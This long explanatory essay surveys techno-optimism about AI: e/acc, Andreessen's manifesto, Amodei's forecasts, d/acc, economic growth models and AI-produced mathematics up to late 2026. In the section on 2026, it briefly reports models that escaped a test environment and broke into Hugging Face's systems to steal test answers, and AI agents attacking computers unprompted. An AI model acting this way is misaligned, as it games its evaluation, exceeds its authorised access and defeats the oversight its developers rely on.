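# Techno-optimism about AI, and the claim that its dangers are overstated or commercially motivated

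## The people and positions in the dispute

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and should go faster. Techno-optimists expect artificial intelligence to cure diseases, speed up science and make the world much richer, and they conclude that slowing it down would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Many of them add that warnings about AI overstate the danger or serve the companies that issue them. Some people who expect very little good from AI agree with these criticisms, so the dispute is not simply between optimists and pessimists.

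The warnings come mostly from AI safety, the research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. The gravest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that misalignment, the failure to do so, may not show until a system has more autonomy or capability than it had in testing.

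A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights (the trained parameters, or numbers, that determine how it behaves), so anyone can download, run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

### Four positions

Accelerationists hold that AI is powerful and good, so everyone should develop it faster. The best known is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. In June 2023 the firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he calls developing AI a moral obligation. Andreessen discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first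 four but accepts the fifth, which he would address with existing criminal law and AI-powered defence. He adds that the possibility of China winning is "the scariest of all" the dangers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects benefits on much the same scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he also expects serious danger from loss of control over AI systems, their misuse in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. He and Andreessen agree about most of what AI can do, but disagree about whether that much capability is dangerous in itself.

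A different group thinks AI is useful but ordinary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, call it a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They think it may change a great deal, but over decades, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, also thinks the extreme fears are misplaced. He expects machines to surpass humans one day, but he thinks today's language models are the wrong design for it and that engineers will be able to give the eventual machines goals that keep them under control. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds a similar view to this group. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety, an engineering matter, from AI doom.

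Some critics regard both the promises and the fears about AI as sales talk. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote a 2021 paper that compared language models to "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. In their view, a company that warns that its product is terrifyingly powerful is still advertising it, and talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data work.

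Critics can distrust the companies selling AI without doubting that it is dangerous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects that Amodei's company is winning that race, and that nobody should leave the industry to police itself. Karpf and Bender are both rude about technology executives, but grouping them together for that reason would misrepresent Karpf's position.

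Andreessen and the normal-technology writers, Narayanan and Kapoor, both dismiss the fear that an AI system will escape human control and do catastrophic damage, but for different reasons. Andreessen expects "an intelligence takeoff" but argues that AI will have no will of its own, because software has no wants. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become powerful so quickly. AI systems proving famous theorems supports Andreessen's forecast and is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology. AI agents attacking computers that nobody told them to attack counts against Andreessen's claim that machines have no goals, but does little to undermine the claim that adoption will be slow. Because the two arguments conflict, anyone who cites both camps against the safety researchers eventually has to choose between them.

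### From the extropians to e/acc

The accelerationist position is older than its present name. In the 1990s a loose circle of libertarians and futurists ran a mailing list about life extension, mind uploading, digital money and space settlement. They called themselves extropians, after "extropy", a word invented to mean the opposite of entropy. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter, describes the newer movement as mostly about AI for now but really about everything the extropians used to discuss. The safety side has roots in the same circle, and much of the bitterness since then has been between people with that shared background. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI might end humanity, both posted to the extropians' list.

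Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a recorded conversation with Andreessen, he recalled how the founders met in online audio rooms and bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

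The movement's founding theory dates from July 2022, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to derive a politics from thermodynamics. It goes roughly like this:

1. Matter that is out of equilibrium tends to rearrange itself so as to capture energy from its surroundings. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
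2. Life is one result of that tendency, and intelligence is a faster version of it. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, since it steers resources towards whatever proves useful to civilisation.
3. By a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Heavy regulation reduces variance, so it slows adaptation.
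4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

The last step of the argument is the weak one. Even if the universe favours energy-hungry futures, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help bring them about. A reader made this point in a comment under the post, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe would like her nutrients back. Fisher's theorem is also risky to borrow, since it describes populations in which selection works by letting the less fit variants die out. That may be tolerable for start-ups, but it is less so when there is only one civilisation.

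The notes also contain a better argument that doesn't depend on physics. Regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and poor information that gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, so their attempts to steer the system will often go wrong. The economist Friedrich Hayek made much the same argument about central planning.

E/acc also differs from most techno-optimism in not favoring biological intelligence. Jezos and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist who thinks intelligence must move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars. For this part of the movement, the replacement of humans by machines would not necessarily be a disaster. They disagree with the safety researchers about values, and no evidence about how AI systems behave could settle that disagreement.

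### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

A joke among a few accounts became a public cause in 2023, in reaction to growing alarm about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. At the end of May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" gave cover to profiteering "bootleggers".

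*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, resembles a creed, with much of it written in single sentences that begin "We believe". Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology, and he holds that "everything good is downstream of growth". He considers free markets the best way to organise the work because the relevant knowledge is spread among buyers and sellers, and no planner can collect it. He calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term borrowed from the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land. It runs on intelligence and energy, and he wants both driven "to infinity". He believes the human population could then pass 50 billion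 and settle other planets.

Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver". He concludes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

The section that drew the most attention is titled "The Enemy". Andreessen says that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that a "mass demoralization campaign" has spread these ideas for six decades under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His other enemies include stagnation, socialism and central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and cartels, regulatory capture (regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public), the "ivory tower", and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show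 it to be safe. In place of references, he lists more than fifty "patron saints". The list includes Adam Smith, Land, the two e/acc founders under their pseudonyms, a fictional Ayn Rand hero, and the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's 1909 manifesto in a line about technology as a "violent assault" on the unknown.

The Manifesto mentions existential risk only as a slogan of its enemies, and it does not demonstrate that AI is safe. The arguments against existential risk, which are limited, are in the June essay. Andreessen also insists that techno-optimism is neither a political philosophy nor a utopian one. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims the day after the Manifesto was published, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is plainly right about the politics at least, since the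 Manifesto names statism and socialism as enemies.

The Manifesto is more conventional than e/acc in that Andreessen puts people at the centre of the future he wants. He writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us". He shares the impatience of e/acc's founders but, unlike them, he cares which kind of mind spreads into space.

### A middle position: d/acc

Six weeks later, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, published the most developed reply from inside the technology world. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's general enthusiasm for technology but makes an exception for a few dangers, above all superintelligent AI.

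Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as air filtering, quick vaccine design and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues for each part by describing what would happen without it. Without the preference for defence, d/acc would be e/acc with power spread more widely, and would not protect people if attacking were easier than defending or if AI systems disempowered humans as a whole. Without decentralization, safety would depend on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, humanity would lose benefits whose value is hard to overstate, and whoever cheated on the slowdown would pull ahead.

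Buterin admits that it troubled him to hear that, if powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and someone has to slow the dangerous work as well. His answer begins with legal liability for users, deployers and developers of AI. If that proves too weak, he would have governments acquire the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to fit industrial AI chips with hardware that stops them working unless three international bodies sign off every week. That is a drastic power for an admirer of decentralization to want, and it shows that d/acc is far from a compromise on speed alone, since Buterin would build fast but keep the ability to slow down. In April 2026, he and Verdon were still arguing about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, on a podcast that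 the venture firm a16z posted as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

### From the turn to speed to the quarrel of 2026

US policy moved towards the accelerationists in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order that had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the administration titled its July action plan *Winning the Race*. But the administration has not followed this approach consistently. In the early summer of 2026, Nolan reports, its export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

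The argument intensified again that July. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). OpenAI then disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Within days, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress so that safety work can keep up, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

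The dispute intensified in September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replying to such worries that "We can't pause" because China won't. Days later Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, called for slower progress, and Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that two of his chief rivals supported him. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, saw commercial motives behind the call.

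A backlash followed at once. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a stream of posts that called safety advocates doomers, cultists and agents of the left, and notes that Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX". Johnston runs an AI watchdog group and is a party to the dispute, but he records that some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry. The exchanges among intellectuals were not much gentler. In October the essayist Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, challenged Pinker to a debate. When Pinker declined, Alexander (2026) called his writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

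By late November Alexander was also being criticized from the other side. He had argued that worried employees should not simply quit, because the more careful companies may need to stay ahead, build the dangerous systems first and use their lead to make them safe. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this plan, though well intended, is in practice the same as the nationalist case for racing, because under both, the people who consider themselves the good guys should accelerate.

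## How more intelligence is supposed to solve large problems

Techno-optimists' hopes for AI rest on a short argument:

1. People overcome problems such as disease and poverty mainly by thinking well about them.
2. Good thinking has always been scarce. It takes decades to educate a scientist, and only so many people can become one.
3. AI makes good thinking plentiful, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for.
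4. The problems should therefore fall much faster than they used to.

The argument depends heavily on the word "mainly" in its first step. If thinking is one of several things needed to solve a problem, more of it will help only until another runs short.

### Andreessen's version and Amodei's

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen says social science has shown that smarter people do better in almost everything, including health, income, creativity and parenting. He also credits intelligence with lifting humanity out of mud huts and raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, a figure far above what economic historians usually estimate. He expects AI to improve all these outcomes further by augmenting human intelligence, and he thinks it may bring "the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time".

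The evidence about individuals doesn't carry over well to whole societies. Someone who is cleverer than her colleagues may get the best job, but if everyone becomes cleverer there are no more best jobs than before. History is also a problem for the argument, because the people in the mud huts had much the same brains as people today. The difference is in what each generation inherits, such as writing, tools, laws, machinery and tested knowledge. Andreessen could reply that all of these are products of earlier thinking, which is partly fair. But people also needed time to build and test them, and he doesn't estimate how much of that time better thinking would have saved.

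Amodei tries to answer that question in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He first defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory staff. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

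He doesn't think such a country would transform the world in days, and he finds it equally implausible that it would make little difference. To find out where the truth lies, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots (the benefit of adding one more) is low. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence: for a given problem, how much would being smarter help, and what would run short instead? He lists five limits:

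- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a perfect reasoner could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and misplaced fears hold back technologies that work, and nuclear power is one of his examples.
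- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Several of these limits loosen with time. A good enough biologist might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. Amodei therefore expects AI to run into these limits at first and then gradually find ways around many of them.

Amodei's most detailed case is biology, a field he has worked in. He estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing. He thinks hundreds more remain to be found and that more talent would find them faster. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and many of the projects were cheap. Some discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR,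 a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could work on them at once. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time regardless of how intelligent the experimenter is.

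The CRISPR story is good evidence that biologists overlook things. But all of Amodei's examples are successes. Nobody has a matching list of ideas that seemed just as promising and then failed in the laboratory, and without one it is hard to tell how much thinking alone could achieve. He openly says that he is guessing.

### What he forecasts

Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 per cent or more, and that doctors could prevent Alzheimer's disease and most genetic disease and cure most mental illness. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weak, as he partly admits, because the earlier gain came mostly from saving children, while another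 doubling would require slowing ageing.

He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend heavily on institutions and human decisions. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. For the economies of the developing world, his "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with an income of about $2,000 a head, up to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so income would get close to China's level only after about ten years, and population growth would slow the rise per head.

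He gives no numbers for energy and climate. He expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, making it much cheaper to limit climate change. He also expects better crops and a second Green Revolution. He makes no such promise about peace or democracy, since AI can help both sides in a conflict. This is an exception to the argument from intelligence, because one side's added intelligence can cancel out the other's.

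Amodei's 5-to-10-year forecast in 2024 started from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In September 2026 he repeated the forecast for disease but counted from then, giving a range of 2031 to 2036.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much a bottleneck (the slowest necessary step) matters. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. Then

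overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 10 years to develop, including 4 years of laboratory work before human trials begin. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years. Trials and approval still take 6 years, so the total is 6.4 years, and the whole process is only 1.56 times faster. An infinitely fast laboratory would save just another 0.4 years, while halving the time for trials and approval would save 3 years.

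Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects AI to design drugs whose benefits are just as clear and that take about a year from start to finish. If the human stage of the illustrative drug took a year, the total would be 1.4 years and the speed-up about sevenfold. This is possible for some diseases. But the vaccine trials were quick partly because many volunteers were soon exposed to the virus, whereas researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait years to see who develops the disease. To avoid the wait, they would need an early biological sign that reliably predicts it, and Amodei himself says such markers are perhaps the most important tool missing from research on ageing.

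The formula is also too pessimistic in one way, because it measures how long one drug takes without accounting for how many are being developed at once. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and there were enough patients and money to test them all, ten times as many drugs could arrive each year even though each still took 6.4 years. But the first would still arrive too late for researchers to learn from it and finish a successor within a decade. Amodei's timetable therefore requires shorter trials as well as more ideas.

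The economist Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence" into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Laboratories in the model have a fixed budget and can move money towards whatever is slowing them down. The gain from AI depends on how many research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how far more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. In Jones's main example, which assumes fairly strong bottlenecks, infinitely productive machines for everything in that third would make research only 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of those machine tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators did the rest, research would be 1.44 times faster.

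The possible speedup becomes large when AI also takes over work that human researchers do now. If it took over a quarter of their tasks and all the machines were infinitely good at what they do, research could go up to 4 times faster. At 90 per cent of their tasks, it could go 225 times faster, but this figure depends heavily on the strength of the bottleneck. In the strictest case, where no amount of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another, Jones's equation reduces to the simple formula above (with shares of spending instead of shares of time), and 225 falls to 15 under the same assumption about what AI can do.

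Jones concludes that the gain from more intelligence will vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so a superintelligent system could make progress many times faster. In drug development or particle physics, much of the work is running experiments, so the gain may be modest. The wave of AI proofs in 2026 fits this view, but it is weak evidence about how fast medicine will advance, because medicine depends more on experiments.

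### How much economic growth to expect

Forecasts for the whole economy differ even more than those for research. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives one of the lowest estimates. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that the productivity gain across the economy is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI could help with about 20 per cent of work tasks in the United States, and that firms will find it profitable to use it for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggest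 a saving of about 27 per cent on labour, which he converts to about 15.4 per cent of the total cost of the work. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.71 per cent over the decade, or about 0.07 per cent a year.

AI Frontiers contrasts this figure of 0.71 per cent with a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18 per cent a year, and describes the gap as 25-fold. But 0.71 per cent is a ten-year total, so the gap in annual growth is about 250-fold.

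Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but some of his inputs come from tools that are now several generations old. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, roughly ten times his figure. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two higher estimates, both published in 2023, of 1.5 points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek. But even if firms handed 40 per cent of tasks to AI at the same saving, Acemoglu's calculation would give a gain of only about 6 per cent over ten years. To forecast explosive growth, an economist has to assume that AI also changes how fast new ideas appear.

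### How growth could explode

Suppose A stands for the capability of AI systems and grows at the rate A^φ, where φ measures how much existing capability helps to create more. If φ is below 1, A's percentage growth rate falls toward zero. If φ equals 1, A grows by a steady percentage. If φ is above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time, which economists call a singularity. For example, with φ = 2 and A starting at 1, A = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and infinite at 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the result means only that growth becomes extremely fast before something outside the equation stops it.

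φ falls as researchers use up the easy ideas and new ones get harder to find. But if AI systems can do research, better AI means more and better researchers, which raises φ. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many such feedback loops, in which progress in one field helps research in others and a richer economy can pay for more research and more chips. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, the singularity comes within six years.

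In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues explain that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector is enough to make growth explosive, and 8 per cent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. They add that an economy just past the threshold might still take many decades to explode. Korinek, one of the four economists behind this work, is now at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that gains from such expectations, though they disclose this and say that he did the research while at the University of Virginia.

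The 13 per cent threshold looks low because it rests on an explicit assumption. In the standard Cobb-Douglas equation, a given percentage increase in AI's work always adds a fixed percentage to output, however scarce human work becomes by comparison, which rules out bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions a different assumption common in such models, that research divides neatly among any number of researchers. A million AI scientists are less useful if most have to wait for the same result. The article still concludes that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

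### Weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford thinks growth may well accelerate, but slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his starting point, which is that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

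He calls such steps weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, it can't do so at all. At 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, no single task can hold the economy back for good. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share p of the economy while everything else stayed the same. With σ for the elasticity, output would be multiplied by

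(1 / (1 − p))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this is the same as the bottleneck formula with an infinitely fast laboratory. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, and the cognitive work that AI might take over is estimated at about a third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in GDP from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
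| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which even infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

They then assume that automation spreads over time and also speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast scenario already looks doubtful because it starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, whereas US GDP grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025, according to figures quoted in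 Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

The slow scenario has a weakness too, because it depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well, the rate at which machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti got their estimate from ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". The estimate implies that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

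### What separates the forecasts

The two models are more alike than their headline results suggest. Growth also explodes in the weak-links model once machines can do every task. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important in the economy, but argue that automation could spread fast enough to overcome them. The two sides disagree about how well abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work and, if it can't do so very well, how soon machines will take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks likely to need people for decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

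Many of the remaining tasks are physical. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not. Amodei's country of geniuses, which has no bodies, might design good robots, but somebody would still have to build the factories to make them before the economy could grow as models of explosive growth predict.

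The most thorough recent survey shows that economists can expect very capable AI and still forecast modest growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) found a median forecast of 2.5 per cent growth a year in every group they asked, compared with about 2 per cent in typical medium-run official and private forecasts. The groups were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The researchers also asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI would match highly competent chief executives and robots would outperform people at household and factory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists give this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. Even in that scenario, their median forecast is growth of only 3.5 per cent a year, which would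 make the US economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than under their main forecast. Disagreement about AI's capabilities explains only 5.2 per cent of the variation between forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution.

The survey ended in February 2026, before that summer's rapid progress, so the 14 per cent may be out of date. That objection applies less to the 3.5 per cent, because the economists assumed rapid progress when they gave it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to weak links. The economists seem to have the better case for the next decade, since electricity and computing were also expected to change everything, yet growth stayed near 2 per cent. History is a poor guide beyond that, because every earlier technology left people with essential work to do, and the forecasts of explosive growth concern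 machines that might not leave them any.

Slow growth wouldn't prove Amodei wrong about disease, because GDP is a poor measure of health. Conversable Economist points out that AI-based research might give people decades more of healthy life, which could matter more to them than any effect on economic output. The drug example is a better test of that hope than any growth model. Weak links are also a problem for techno-optimists, because a benefit requires every link in the chain to hold, while breaking one may be enough to do serious harm. Charles Jones therefore warns that the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may also bring its risks sooner. A system that is superhuman only at software might add little to GDP but still enable someone to hack the financial system.

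## What AI has delivered in science, medicine and the economy

By December 2026, there were enough measured results to compare with these forecasts. The results are most impressive in mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and more modest where the work depends on patients, pupils, customers and institutions.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and a 17-million-line formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

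A single proof could be luck, so a count is more informative. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and looked at when mathematicians or machines had resolved the top 100. Thirty-two of those resolutions came in the six months before the article appeared in early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best earlier year had four, so the pace was about 16 times the old record.

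Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So most of these AI results did not come from finding a single case that refutes a general claim, which a machine can sometimes do by searching hard, without much insight.

The proportion is much the same in the largest single batch of results. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 21 per cent of them were counterexamples. The papers contain full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The company has since withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, and Leech and colleagues consider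 repairs normal in research at this level. They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt had cost as much as a success, the total would have been between $400,000 and $4 million, which is very little compared with the cost of a drug trial.

djbinder's ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which is not quite the same as how much the answer matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, makes the point that results differ in significance, and its creators asked mathematicians to help sort the problems into tiers. A count of solved problems also leaves out the part of mathematics that consists of inventing concepts and deciding what to ask.

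None of this measures human welfare, and so far the effect on welfare is close to zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the day of OpenAI's release one of the biggest in mathematical history, but he writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners constantly use to split signals into their frequencies. For n data points, the old method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. The new one replaces log n with log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, leaving aside constant factors, that saves less than a trillionth of the steps.

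Other results confirm what experts already believed. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. If a large class of hard problems has no fast solution, as nearly everyone assumes, the proof implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than the best approximations already known. Computer scientists had used the conjecture as a working assumption for years, so few will now change how they work.

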